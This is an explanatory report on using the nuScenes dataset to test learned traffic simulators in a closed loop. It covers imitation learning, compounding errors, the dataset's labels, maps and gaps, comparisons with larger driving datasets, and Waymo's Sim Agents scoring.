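# The nuScenes driving dataset as a test bed for learned traffic simulators

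## What is a learned traffic simulator, and why is it tested in a closed loop?

A traffic simulator for automated driving is a program that moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians over a map of real streets, so that engineers can see how a driving system handles them. In a learned traffic simulator, a model trained on recordings of real driving generates the movements. Older simulators follow hand-written rules or replay a recording. Many experiments with learned simulators use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its makers built it to test perception, meaning the recognition of objects in sensor data, and researchers later began using it for simulation.

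Engineers simulate traffic mainly because serious accidents are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, before their record of deaths and injuries could show how reliable they were. Even under aggressive assumptions about testing, they estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

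A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and it calls for validated virtual testing environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers' virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", UN News (2026) reported, so a manufacturer that relies on simulated traffic needs evidence that it behaves like real traffic.

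### Near misses and time to collision

Testers most want a simulator to supply safety-critical scenarios, which are traffic situations that end in a collision or come close to one. Closeness is usually measured by time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the most used measure of how critical a situation is, and traces it to Hayward in 1972.

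When one car follows another, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car doing 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 20 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so time to collision is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. If the car in front then slows to 5 m/s when the gap is down to 15 metres, the closing speed rises to 10 m/s and time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. For paths that cross, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) instead divides the second car's distance from the crossing point by its speed.

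Time to collision is calculated as if vehicles will keep their current motion, so it can miss dangerous situations. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as infinite whenever the predicted motion never leads to a collision. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, one 2 metres behind the other, therefore have an infinite time to collision until the front car brakes.

### What moves the other cars

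A log is a recording of real driving that contains the positions over time of the recording vehicle and the road users around it. The ego vehicle is the car that carried the sensors in the recording or, in a test, the car whose driving system is being evaluated. Every other simulated road user is an agent. In most nuScenes experiments, the agents are vehicles.

The simplest way to move agents is log replay, which sends each one along its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024), the paper behind the nuPlan driving benchmark, describes replay as a near-perfect recreation of the recorded data that soon stops fitting the situation once the ego vehicle departs from what its human driver did.

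Hand-written rules let agents react. The standard set is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and from the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car in front. The desired gap s\* grows with speed and with closing speed. On an empty road s is very large, so the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. Behind a slower car the last term grows and makes the car brake.

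The braking rule moves a car's braking towards its comfortable rate without letting it crash. A car doing 10 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. If its comfortable rate is 2 m/s², the model (with its smaller terms left out) brakes at 2.5² / 2, or about 3.1 m/s². This is harder than necessary, so the braking needed falls towards 2 m/s². With 50 metres to spare, the car needs 1 m/s² and the model applies only 0.5, so the braking needed rises towards 2 m/s².

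Treiber and colleagues designed the Intelligent Driver Model for a single lane. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues make their rule-driven vehicles follow the centre line of the lane, but still replay pedestrians and cyclists from the log because their behaviour is hard to model. A more serious limitation is that a model built never to crash represents careless drivers poorly. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest for traffic simulators in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. They judge replayed agents too aggressive, since nothing makes them give way, and agents under the Intelligent Driver Model too accommodating. They set up the contest to encourage behaviour between these two extremes, and the usual approach is to train a model on logs.

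### Learning to drive from recordings

The core of a learned simulator is a policy, a function that takes an agent's surroundings as input and returns its next action. *BITS* (2022), a simulator that Xu, Chen and colleagues ran on nuScenes scenes, gives its policy a piece of the map and the recent positions, headings and speeds of the agent and its neighbours. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the action into the agent's position a tenth of a second later.

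Training treats the recorded drivers as demonstrators. Researchers cut the logs into N pairs, each consisting of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human driver then took. They adjust the policy's parameters θ to make the average error as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ(sᵢ) is the policy's action in situation sᵢ, and ℓ measures how far that action is from the recorded one. This method is called behaviour cloning. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) call it the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning.

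A log leaves out much that the driver knew, including the driver's intentions, as Xu and colleagues point out, and the turn signals of nearby cars. Two drivers in what looks like the same situation may do different things, one turning left and the other going straight. Many models therefore output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it. A rollout is one run of a simulation from a starting scene, and with such a model two rollouts from the same scene can end quite differently.

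### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the model receives a stretch of real driving history and predicts a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The tester never carries out the prediction, so however bad it was, the next prediction starts from a place where a human driver actually was.

In a closed-loop test, each action changes the scene from which the policy computes the next action. Montali and colleagues required this in their contest. The simulator starts with a map, the state of the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion. From these, each agent's policy computes that agent's next position, and a separate policy does the same for the ego vehicle. The simulator moves everyone forward by a tenth of a second and adds the new positions to the history. It repeats this 80 times to produce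 8 seconds of traffic. A model that uses the last 1.1 seconds as its input soon receives only simulated motion. The rules exclude programs that compute all 80 positions at the start, because their agents could not respond to anything the ego vehicle did later.

Many simulators plan more than one step ahead. The replanning interval is how long a simulator follows a plan before making a new one. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) plans 2 seconds of motion, carries out the first half-second, discards the rest and plans again, which makes 16 plans in an 8-second rollout.

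Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same drivers in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored several planners, the part of a driving system that decides the car's path, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the open loop, UrbanDriver, a neural network trained by imitation, scored 0.90, and a rule-based planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.30. In the closed loop, among replayed traffic, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the rule-based planner 0.73. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human's path, while the closed-loop score covers factors such as collisions, progress and comfort, so the change in ranking is more informative than UrbanDriver's fall from 0.90 to 0.68. The rule-based planner follows the lane at a sensible distance from the car ahead, which is a decent way to drive but a poor prediction of what a particular human will do.

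### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy steers an agent round a bend and its first action leaves the car 10 centimetres too far left. In an open-loop test, this small error doesn't affect the next input. In a closed loop, the next input includes the displaced car. The recorded drivers were seldom that far left, so the policy has fewer examples to learn from and its next action is a little less reliable, which might leave the car 25 centimetres off. The agent in the next lane, also under a learned policy, moves over to make room and enters an unfamiliar position too. A few seconds later, the first car may be straddling the lane marking at an angle that appears nowhere in the logs, where training doesn't constrain what the policy does. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift.

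Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how a learner's mistakes accumulate. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps, because one early mistake may spoil every step that follows. A 20-second scene at ten steps a second has T = 200. With ε = 0.001, a learner that always returned to the expert's path would average 0.2 mistakes per scene, while one that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 19. Doubling the length of the scene would nearly quadruple the second average.

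How far this worst case applies to driving depends on whether the driver can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues propose a remedy named DAgger, in which the learner drives, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, the answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could have got back on track within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without an assumption of this kind, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert as it learns. The assumption seems reasonable for lane-keeping, where a driver who has drifted 30 centimetres steers back almost at once, but not for pulling out in front of an oncoming lorry. DAgger is also hard to apply to traffic simulators because nobody can go back and question the drivers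 recorded in a log.

Researchers can train a policy in a closed loop by letting it drive for many steps and correcting it for where it ends up. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues compared training methods using one network design and ten-second recordings from German motorway entries and exits. They tested every model in a closed loop, so only the training differed. Under three versions of behaviour cloning, between 2.7% and 3.1% of agents collided. After further training on whole rollouts, with a penalty for distance from the recorded paths, the figure was 0.5%, slightly below the 0.8% for the Intelligent Driver Model with an added lane-changing rule. One adversarial closed-loop method still had 2.9% of its agents colliding, with wide variation between training runs.

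Changing the replanning interval shows the same effect. Montali and colleagues ran Wayformer, a motion-prediction model trained in the open loop, as a traffic simulator. When it replanned every tenth of a second, it scored 0.338 on their combined measure of realism. Replanning every half-second raised the score to 0.575, compared with 0.722 for a copy of the true recording. This is probably because each new plan feeds the model's own errors back into it, so errors compound less when it replans less often. But an agent that replans every half-second cannot react between plans, and in the earlier example, with 1.5 seconds to collision, half a second is a third of the time left.

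The difficulty is greater for dangerous traffic. Xu and colleagues write that logs "contain almost no safety-critical situations such as collisions or driving off-road". Testers care about the states just before a crash, which are also where a policy trained on ordinary driving has the least training data. An open-loop test on ordinary logs would include very few of them.

### Testing the traffic or testing the driver

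A closed-loop test runs two programs together, a driving system that controls the ego vehicle and a traffic model that controls the other road users, and it can evaluate either one. Montali and colleagues express the simulated world as the probability of the ego vehicle's next position given the history, multiplied by the probability of everyone else's next positions given the same history. To test a driving system, engineers keep the traffic model fixed and check whether the ego vehicle makes progress safely and comfortably. To test a traffic simulator, they check whether the agents move as real road users do.

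A collision is usually a failure when a driving system is being tested, but not necessarily when a simulator is. It may be a failure of the simulator if the agents hit each other for no reason a human would recognise, but Montali and colleagues note that some real drivers are distracted and that a bad planner should sometimes hit realistic agents. They criticise methods that generate traffic and then discard the versions with collisions, since the driving system may have caused some of those crashes.

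The choice of traffic also affects the score of the driving system being tested. When Karnchanachari and colleagues replaced replayed traffic with agents that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the score of the planner built on that same model rose from 0.73 to 0.76, while UrbanDriver's fell from 0.68 to 0.67. They warn that the shared assumptions may give the rule-based planner an unfair advantage. A driving system's score is therefore hard to interpret until someone has examined the traffic around it. This report is mainly about how that traffic is examined, and most of the nuScenes experiments test the simulator. In *BITS*, for instance, copies of one policy drive all the cars, and no separate driving system is tested.

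## What does nuScenes contain?

The name nuScenes is short for "nuTonomy scenes". MIT researchers founded nuTonomy, which in 2016 opened a pilot self-driving taxi service in One North, a district of Singapore. The company later recorded the dataset with the same vehicles (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). It released a sample in September 2018 and the full dataset in March 2019, according to the dataset's own paper, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). nuTonomy has since become Motional, whose *nuScenes devkit*, the official software for reading the data, was updated as recently as August 2025.

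### Two cars in two cities

The recordings come from two Renault Zoes, small electric cars with identical sensors. Although the cars came from a self-driving fleet, expert humans drove them, so the ego vehicle's path in every nuScenes log shows how a skilled person drove.

Each car carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances. The cameras cover the full circle around the car, and each takes 12 pictures a second. The lidar turns 20 times a second and has a range of up to 70 metres. The radars reach up to 250 metres and also measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Caesar and colleagues located the car by matching lidar readings against a map they had built beforehand, and they report an error of 10 centimetres or less.

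Of the labelled moments, 55% are from Boston and the rest are from the Singapore districts of One North (21.5%), Queenstown (13.5%) and Holland Village (10%). People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so a traffic model trained on the whole dataset has to learn both. About 12% of the labelled moments are at night and 19% are in rain, though the team counted a scene as rainy whenever there were drops on the windscreen.

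### From fifteen hours of driving to 1,000 scenes

The team made nuScenes from 84 recordings picked from a larger collection. Caesar and colleagues report that these recordings total 15 hours and 242 kilometres, at an average of 16 km/h. (Fong and colleagues count 83 recordings and 14.8 hours.) The team cut 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from them, about 5.5 hours in total, and left the rest out of the dataset. At the same average speed, the published scenes would cover about 90 of the 242 kilometres.

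People picked interesting scenes by hand, looking for dense traffic at junctions and roadworks, rare objects such as ambulances and animals, manoeuvres such as lane changes, and risky behaviour such as jaywalking. They added others to vary the location, weather and light. Most of the data come from junctions.

The team's selection of scenes is mostly an advantage for simulation, since 20 seconds at a busy junction contain more interaction than 20 seconds on an empty road. But it makes nuScenes a poor guide to how often events happen. The number of jaywalkers, for example, depends on how many the team wanted, and even this selection contains very few dangerous events. The scenes are also less varied than their number suggests, because one drive can supply several non-overlapping scenes. The 84 drives supply an average of about 12 scenes each, and scenes from the same drive often have much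 the same weather, time of day and driver.

### Boxes twice a second

The dataset has a keyframe every half-second, when the camera and lidar readings line up closely in time. The labelling company Scale AI marked the objects in each keyframe with three-dimensional boxes. Seven numbers define each box: its centre (x, y and z), its width, length and height, and its yaw, the direction it faces on the ground plane. Each box also has one of 23 object classes, including cars, buses, adults, traffic cones and animals.

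Eight attributes describe what an object is doing. A vehicle is labelled as moving, stopped or parked, a cycle as with or without a rider, and a pedestrian as moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. Separating stopped from parked vehicles is useful in simulation because a car waiting at a junction will soon drive off and a parked one probably won't.

All the boxes of one object share an identifier, so they form a track. According to the official nuScenes tutorial, identifiers link boxes only within a scene, so a bus that appears in two scenes counts as two objects. A typical keyframe has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. The most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

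Fong and colleagues report that the team then checked each object's class and size once, since neither changes, and then the position, direction and attributes of each box. The team also found several missing labels by watching videos of the scenes with the boxes drawn in.

Two labelling practices affect simulation. To save time, annotators had software interpolate some box positions from those before and after, so part of the smoothness of a recorded track may come from the labelling tool. Beyond the lidar's range, annotators took a vehicle's distance from the radar and often assumed a typical length for its type. Small errors in distance or length hardly matter for recognising a lorry, but they can make two recorded vehicles overlap when the real ones never touched, which complicates any count of collisions.

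### Training, validation and withheld labels

The team compared many ways to divide the scenes into three sets and kept the one that best balanced Boston against Singapore and ordinary conditions against rain and night.

| Set | Scenes | Approximate driving time | Keyframes | Box labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 700 | 3 h 53 min | 28,130 | public |
| Validation | 150 | 50 min | 6,019 | public |
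| Test | 150 | 50 min | 6,008 | withheld |

Withholding the test labels makes sense for perception. A research group runs its detector on the test images and submits the resulting boxes, and the organisers score them against the hidden labels. A traffic simulator can't be tested this way because it needs the labels as input. Without them, there are no vehicles to place at the start of a scene and no recorded paths to compare with the simulated ones. The official leaderboards that Fong and colleagues list cover detection, tracking and the labelling of lidar points, but not simulation.

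Simulation researchers therefore train on the 700 training scenes and report results on the validation scenes, which total only 50 minutes. Anyone can use these scenes as often as they like. A group that tries twenty settings and publishes the one with the best validation score has in effect tuned its model on the same data used to test it.

The usual precaution is to hold out some of the training scenes for tuning and save the validation scenes for the final test. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) did this in *CoverNet* for motion prediction, the task of forecasting where a vehicle will go. They removed vehicles that stood still throughout the forecast period or left the mapped area. That left 32,186 observations (each is one vehicle at one moment) for training, 8,560 for tuning and 9,041 from the validation scenes for the final test. The code for nuScenes's own prediction challenge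 followed in March 2020, and the devkit includes their split of the data.

At 20 vehicles per keyframe, the training scenes contain over 560,000 vehicle boxes, so fewer than one in thirteen became an observation. Many of the rest are parked cars, and others belong to vehicles whose tracks end too soon for a six-second forecast. A model therefore has much less moving traffic to learn from than the number of boxes suggests.

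Two papers that both report results on "the validation scenes" may also have tested different vehicles. *Multi-modal anticipation of stochastic trajectories in a dynamic environment* (Dulian and Murray, 2021) likewise used the validation scenes as its test set, but had 5,956 samples instead of 9,041. Scores from two such papers are not directly comparable unless someone runs both models on the same samples.

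The training, validation and test scenes also overlap geographically. They come from the same districts, and Fong and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of validation and test samples lie less than 5 metres from a training sample. They consider this acceptable for perception and planning, since a robotaxi works in a fixed area that its makers know well. Because of the overlap, a traffic simulator's good validation score is evidence of how well it handles new traffic on familiar streets, but little evidence of how well it would handle streets it has never seen.

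### Maps and vehicle data

The first release had only a simple picture of roads and pavements. In July 2019 the company added a map with 11 layers, including the drivable area, lanes, lane dividers, pedestrian crossings, stop lines, car parks and traffic lights. Researchers use the drivable area to check whether a simulated car has left the road.

A later version added the connections between lanes. At a junction, a short segment called a lane connector joins an incoming lane to an outgoing one. If a lane has two connectors, one straight ahead and one to the left, software can use them to identify two legal ways for a car in that lane to continue. A simulator can use this to give a car a route or to check that its path makes sense.

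Annotators drew the map layers over lidar images with pixels 10 centimetres wide, and the checks allowed an error of one pixel. Motional lists some larger faults that remain: two Boston scenes are outside the mapped area, the recorded position of the ego vehicle is slightly wrong in three more scenes, and some lanes do not connect to any other. In the first version of the map, the ego vehicle was off the drivable surface in about ten One North scenes. Motional has corrected this, but a simulator that still used the old map could classify a car as off the road when its human driver was driving normally.

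In February 2020 the company added data from the CAN bus, the internal network through which a car's components communicate. The data include wheel speeds, acceleration, steering angle, throttle and braking. They cover only the recording car, so nuScenes has far better information about that car than about any other vehicle in the scene.

### What a simulator uses

Most traffic simulators use only a small part of the dataset. A scene has about 1,400 camera images, but its vehicle labels are only about 800 boxes, each described by seven numbers. These boxes and the map are usually enough to set up the simulation. The setup instructions for ScenarioNet, a toolkit that converts driving datasets into simulator scenes, include downloading the map and CAN-bus additions along with the main data.

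A model can take pictures as input without using photographs. Phan-Minh and colleagues draw a plan view with the drivable area, crossings and pavements in different colours. They draw the boxes on top, with earlier positions in fainter colours, and rotate the picture so that the vehicle of interest faces upwards. The picture covers 40 metres ahead of the vehicle, 10 metres behind it and 25 metres to each side. *BITS* does not need photographs either.

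A simulated driver therefore receives object positions that people have labelled and checked, without the errors of a real car's perception system, which can miss or misplace objects. Boxes and maps are not enough to test a system that drives from camera images.

### Following one car from boxes to a track

nuScenes labels objects every half-second, while simulators commonly move traffic in steps of a tenth of a second. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 5 metres between labels. The tutorial shows an object with 16 boxes, which span 7.5 seconds if none is missing. At ten positions a second, this track needs 76 positions, so the 60 without labels have to be calculated.

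The simplest method is to draw a straight line between neighbouring labels. If p₁ and p₂ are a car's positions at times t₁ and t₂, its position at a time t between them is

p(t) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

For example, if a car is braking gently on a straight road, its labels might put it at 0, 4.0, 7.5 and 10.5 metres at 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The formula puts it at 0.8 metres after 0.1 seconds, 1.6 metres after 0.2 seconds, and so on. If the car was really slowing at a steady 2 m/s², these positions are wrong by at most about 6 centimetres. In a preliminary analysis, Caesar and colleagues similarly found that labels at this rate could safely be interpolated to 10 or 20 per second.

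Speed is harder, because a box doesn't contain it. The car covered 4.0 metres in the first half-second, 3.5 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so its average speeds were 8, 7 and 6 m/s. A drop of 1 m/s every half-second gives the correct acceleration of −2 m/s². A program that uses the interpolated positions instead finds a constant 8 m/s up to the second label and 7 m/s a tenth of a second later. It wrongly reports no braking for most of the time and emergency braking of 10 m/s² at each label.

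Labelling errors have a similar effect. If the second box is 10 centimetres too far forward, at 4.1 metres, the first two average speeds become 8.2 and 6.8 m/s, and the estimated braking rises by 40%, from 2 to 2.8 m/s².

Fitting a smooth curve through several labels removes the false emergency stops and reduces the effect of a misplaced box, but it can also remove real events. If a driver touches the brake for 0.3 seconds between two labels, the boxes show little trace of it, and no curve can recover it. This loss is small for ordinary traffic, but braking just before a near-collision may be what a tester most wants to know about.

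Every box has a yaw angle, which gives the car's heading at each label, but the headings between labels and the car's turning rate still have to be estimated. A plain average of two headings can be wrong. For example, a car that turns from 179° to −179° has turned by 2°, but the average of the two numbers is 0°, which points the car backwards. Dulian and Murray describe each vehicle's state by its speed, acceleration and rate of heading change, so all three of their motion inputs are estimates.

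Speed estimates are less certain at either end of a track, where there are labels on only one side, and an object with a single box has no measurable speed. The radars measured speed directly, but only the part towards or away from the recording car, and Fong and colleagues report that the radars were not synchronised with the other sensors. The ego vehicle's motion requires much less guesswork because the CAN bus recorded its speed and steering.

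### What is missing

The most obvious gap is the colour of the traffic lights. The map shows where the lights stand and which lanes they control, but the published layers don't record when they were red or green. (Motional says nearly all the values for the lights' positions and orientations are zero in Queenstown and Holland Village.) Suppose two cars approach the same stop line at the same speed on different occasions, and one brakes for a red light while the other drives through on green. Without the colour, a model in training can get identical inputs in both cases, so it learns that drivers sometimes stop there for no visible reason. In a simulation, it may then send cars into the junction from two directions at once. Other traffic gives some clues to the colour, such as a queue starting to move. OpenLane-V2, a later project based partly on nuScenes, labels the state of the lights, but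 a simulator has to bring in those labels separately.

nuScenes also lacks drivers' intentions, except for the recording car, whose planned route is included. For other drivers, it shows only what they did before the scene or their track ended. Researchers can treat a car's last recorded position as its destination, which works well enough if the car has already made its turn. If the car was still waiting at the junction when the 20-second scene ended, its track doesn't show where it was going. Its indicator may be visible in the camera images, but the eight attributes don't cover indicators.

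Annotators labelled an object only where at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a car that passes behind a lorry can disappear from the labels and reappear later. However, Motional notes that a small number of boxes mark objects that were temporarily hidden. Each box also has a visibility grade, based on how much of the object the cameras could see, which helps researchers find doubtful cases.

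Hidden vehicles matter most at the start of a simulation. For example, an oncoming car might be 100 metres away behind a parked bus, travelling at 15 m/s. Three seconds later it comes into view 55 metres away, and its track begins there. A simulator that starts while the car is hidden and places only the vehicles labelled at that moment will leave it out. An agent can then safely turn across the car's path, although the real driver had good reason to wait. If the simulator instead inserts the car when its track begins, the car appears suddenly, perhaps on top of an agent that has moved into that spot.

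The same thing happens at the edge of the sensors' range. If an agent turns into a side street that the recording car's sensors never covered, the street will probably be empty in the simulation, even if the real one had traffic, because the dataset has no data on it. The longer a simulation runs, the more agents can reach such places.

Other gaps are easier to fill with assumptions. The map has no layer for ground height, so simulated streets are flat. It also lacks speed limits, and *Lanelet2 for nuScenes* (Naumann, 2023), which converts the maps to another format, mentions them as something users could add. A box gives a vehicle's outer dimensions but not its wheelbase, the distance between the axles, which Phan-Minh and colleagues need in their steering model. A simulator that uses such a model has to guess the wheelbase of every car and lorry in the scene, and a longer wheelbase means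 a wider turn at a given steering angle.

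## Why use nuScenes rather than a larger dataset?

nuScenes is small for a driving dataset. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, has about a hundred times as many hours. Lyft Level 5, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and nuPlan, which Motional made after nuScenes, each have over two hundred times as many. All four are open to non-commercial research.

| | nuScenes | Lyft Level 5 | Waymo Open Motion | nuPlan |
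|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5.5 | 1,118 | 574 | 1,282 |
| Places | Boston, Singapore | one 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto | six US locations | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore |
| Object labels | by hand | automatic, from the car's own perception system | automatic, made afterwards | automatic, made afterwards |
| Labels per second | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Scene length | 20 s | 25 s | 20 s, cut into overlapping windows of 9.1 s | long drives that users cut up themselves |
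| Traffic-light colours | no | yes | yes | yes, inferred from the traffic |
| Sensor data | cameras, lidar and radar | none | compressed lidar | cameras and lidar for 128 h |
| Built-in closed-loop simulator | no | tutorials only | no (Waymax is separate) | yes |

Most of the hour counts come from a comparison by Karnchanachari and colleagues. Other papers give slightly different totals. For example, *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software package that reads all four datasets, gives 1,500 hours for nuPlan.

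The two kinds of automatic labels differ in quality. Lyft's come from a perception system that can identify objects using only what the sensors have picked up so far. Waymo and Motional labelled their recordings afterwards, so their software could use later frames to correct earlier ones. Motional's software also infers the colour of traffic lights from how vehicles move. It marks a light green if vehicles are crossing the junction in the direction the light controls, and red if they are slowing or waiting in the lane leading up to it.

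### The reasons researchers give

Xu and colleagues tested *BITS* on both Lyft Level 5 and nuScenes. They say they chose nuScenes because its labels are accurate and made by hand, its traffic is denser, its scenarios are more varied, and it covers two cities. They also wanted a small training set, to see how well a method learns from little data.

Their measurements support the point about labels. They count a vehicle as failing if it collides or spends more than a second off the road, and they applied this test to both the recordings and the simulations. The failure rate was 18.4% in the Lyft recordings and 12.0% in the nuScenes recordings. Real drivers hardly ever did either thing, so these figures mostly reflect imprecise bounding boxes that overlap. The nuScenes labels are cleaner than Lyft's but still contain many errors.

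Hand labelling gives nuScenes much less of an advantage over the other two datasets. Ivanovic and colleagues found that vehicles' boxes overlap nearly as rarely in the best automatic labels, such as Waymo's, as in the nuScenes labels. They also checked acceleration and found fewer implausibly harsh events in nuPlan than in nuScenes.

The arguments about variety and density also depend on comparing nuScenes with Lyft. nuScenes covers two cities, which makes it more varied than Lyft's one route in Palo Alto, but Waymo and nuPlan cover more places. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) found more vehicles and more junctions in Waymo's scenes than in nuPlan's Boston scenes, so Waymo is an alternative for researchers who want busy traffic.

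The small training set is a better reason to use nuScenes, at least for comparing methods. Someone who wants the best possible traffic model has no reason to prefer 5.5 hours of training data to 500. Xu and colleagues compared TPP, a simulator adapted from a motion-prediction model, with a version of BITS that lacked its final safety filter, which rejects actions that seem likely to end in a crash or off the road. TPP had the lower failure rate on Lyft, 15.6% against 25.4%, but on nuScenes its rate rose to 49.8% while that of the reduced BITS fell to 14.7%. The datasets differ in more than size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it fits the claim that BITS needs less data.

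### Reasons that can be inferred

nuScenes has most likely remained popular because of shared code. When Xu and colleagues wrote *BITS*, learned traffic simulation had no standard benchmark, so they released their own toolkit, now known as TBSIM, for turning recorded scenes into interactive ones. Researchers with a new idea can download it, train on the nuScenes training scenes and compare their results with those of several existing methods in the same simulator.

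Two papers from 2026 did much the same. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of dangerous traffic, runs it in TBSIM on 100 nuScenes validation scenes, the same number as in *BITS*, and compares it with five earlier methods, including BITS. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also builds on TBSIM and compares its generator with three methods on nuScenes. Both comparisons include CCDiff, from 2025, and the older STRIVE. Both papers use nuScenes as the place where the competing methods already run, and neither argues, in describing its experiments, that it is the best source of dangerous traffic.

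File formats used to be another obstacle to switching. Li, Peng and colleagues complained that each dataset was tied to its own tools. For example, nuPlan's tools were built for imitation learning with a single vehicle, so anyone who wanted to train many vehicles at once had to build a new simulator or adapt an existing one. Their platform converts nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and nuPlan scenes into one format and runs them in the MetaDrive simulator, where the other vehicles can replay their recorded motion or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. The *trajdata* package also reads all four datasets and can start a simulation from a recorded scene. Changing datasets has therefore been fairly easy since 2023, but anyone who wants to keep the old baselines still has to retrain and retune every one.

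Maps may be another reason researchers chose nuScenes. Ivanovic and colleagues found many gaps in the links between lane centres and lane edges in the Waymo maps, which made lane areas difficult to reconstruct, so they left Waymo out of their map-based analyses. The nuScenes maps include the drivable area, but they also have faults. Lanes inside junctions have centre lines but no edges, and many parked cars lie outside the mapped road.

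Two other properties of nuScenes could matter for particular experiments. It includes driving at night and in rain, while Motional excluded night and heavy rain from nuPlan because they would have made the automatic labels worse. Some nuScenes labels are also more than 200 metres from the recording car. Those in Waymo and nuPlan seem to stop at 75 to 80 metres, a distance that an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers in little over five seconds.

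### How the Waymo challenge works

The main alternative to the nuScenes experiments is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues launched in 2023 because researchers did not agree on how to test traffic simulators. Of the 13 earlier evaluation methods they surveyed, ten counted collisions and only five counted off-road driving. They note that a collision count alone is easy to game, because a simulator can avoid crashes by never moving its agents.

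The challenge uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the dataset, Waymo searched its recordings for interactive behaviour, so these scenes were also selected. The challenge has 486,995 scenarios for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. The scenarios overlap because Waymo cut them from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each.

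Waymo hides only the 8 seconds to be simulated in its test scenarios, so entrants still have a starting scene, which the nuScenes test set does not provide. Entrants must simulate every car, cyclist and pedestrian present when the simulation begins, up to 128 including the ego vehicle. They can ignore road users who arrive later. Each simulated road user's bounding box keeps its last recorded size.

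Waymo's current *Sim Agents* rules require 32 rollouts of each scenario. Entrants run their own software and upload only the resulting paths. They can submit to the test set only three times every 30 days, which makes it hard to tune a model by trial and error on that set. Uploading paths is convenient, but the organisers have to rely on entrants' reports to check that a model ran in a closed loop.

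Waymo scores a simulator by how probable it makes the recorded future. In principle, the quantity to minimise is

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log q(futureᵢ | pastᵢ)

where N is the number of scenarios and q is the probability density that the simulator gives to what really happened in scenario i, given its past. A low value means that the simulator treats real events as likely. But a future can contain 128 road users at 80 moments, or 10,240 positions, and 32 rollouts are far too few to estimate the probability of that exact combination. The scoring therefore looks at one feature at a time.

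Suppose a car approaches a junction, and after 4 seconds it has stopped in 12 of the 32 rollouts and is moving at about 8 m/s in the other 20. If the real car stopped, the simulated probability of that outcome is 12/32, or 0.375. If the simulated car had driven on in all 32 rollouts, the probability would be zero before any smoothing. A simulator therefore scores better when its rollouts cover the different things that drivers might do, even though the log contains only one of them.

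Waymo makes this calculation for ten features. Four describe a road user's motion: its speed, its acceleration, its turning rate and how quickly that turning rate changes. Three describe interaction: whether it collides, its distance from the nearest other road user, and time to collision. The remaining three are whether it leaves the road, how far it is from the road's edge, and whether it runs a red light. The final score is a weighted average of the ten scores, and higher is better.

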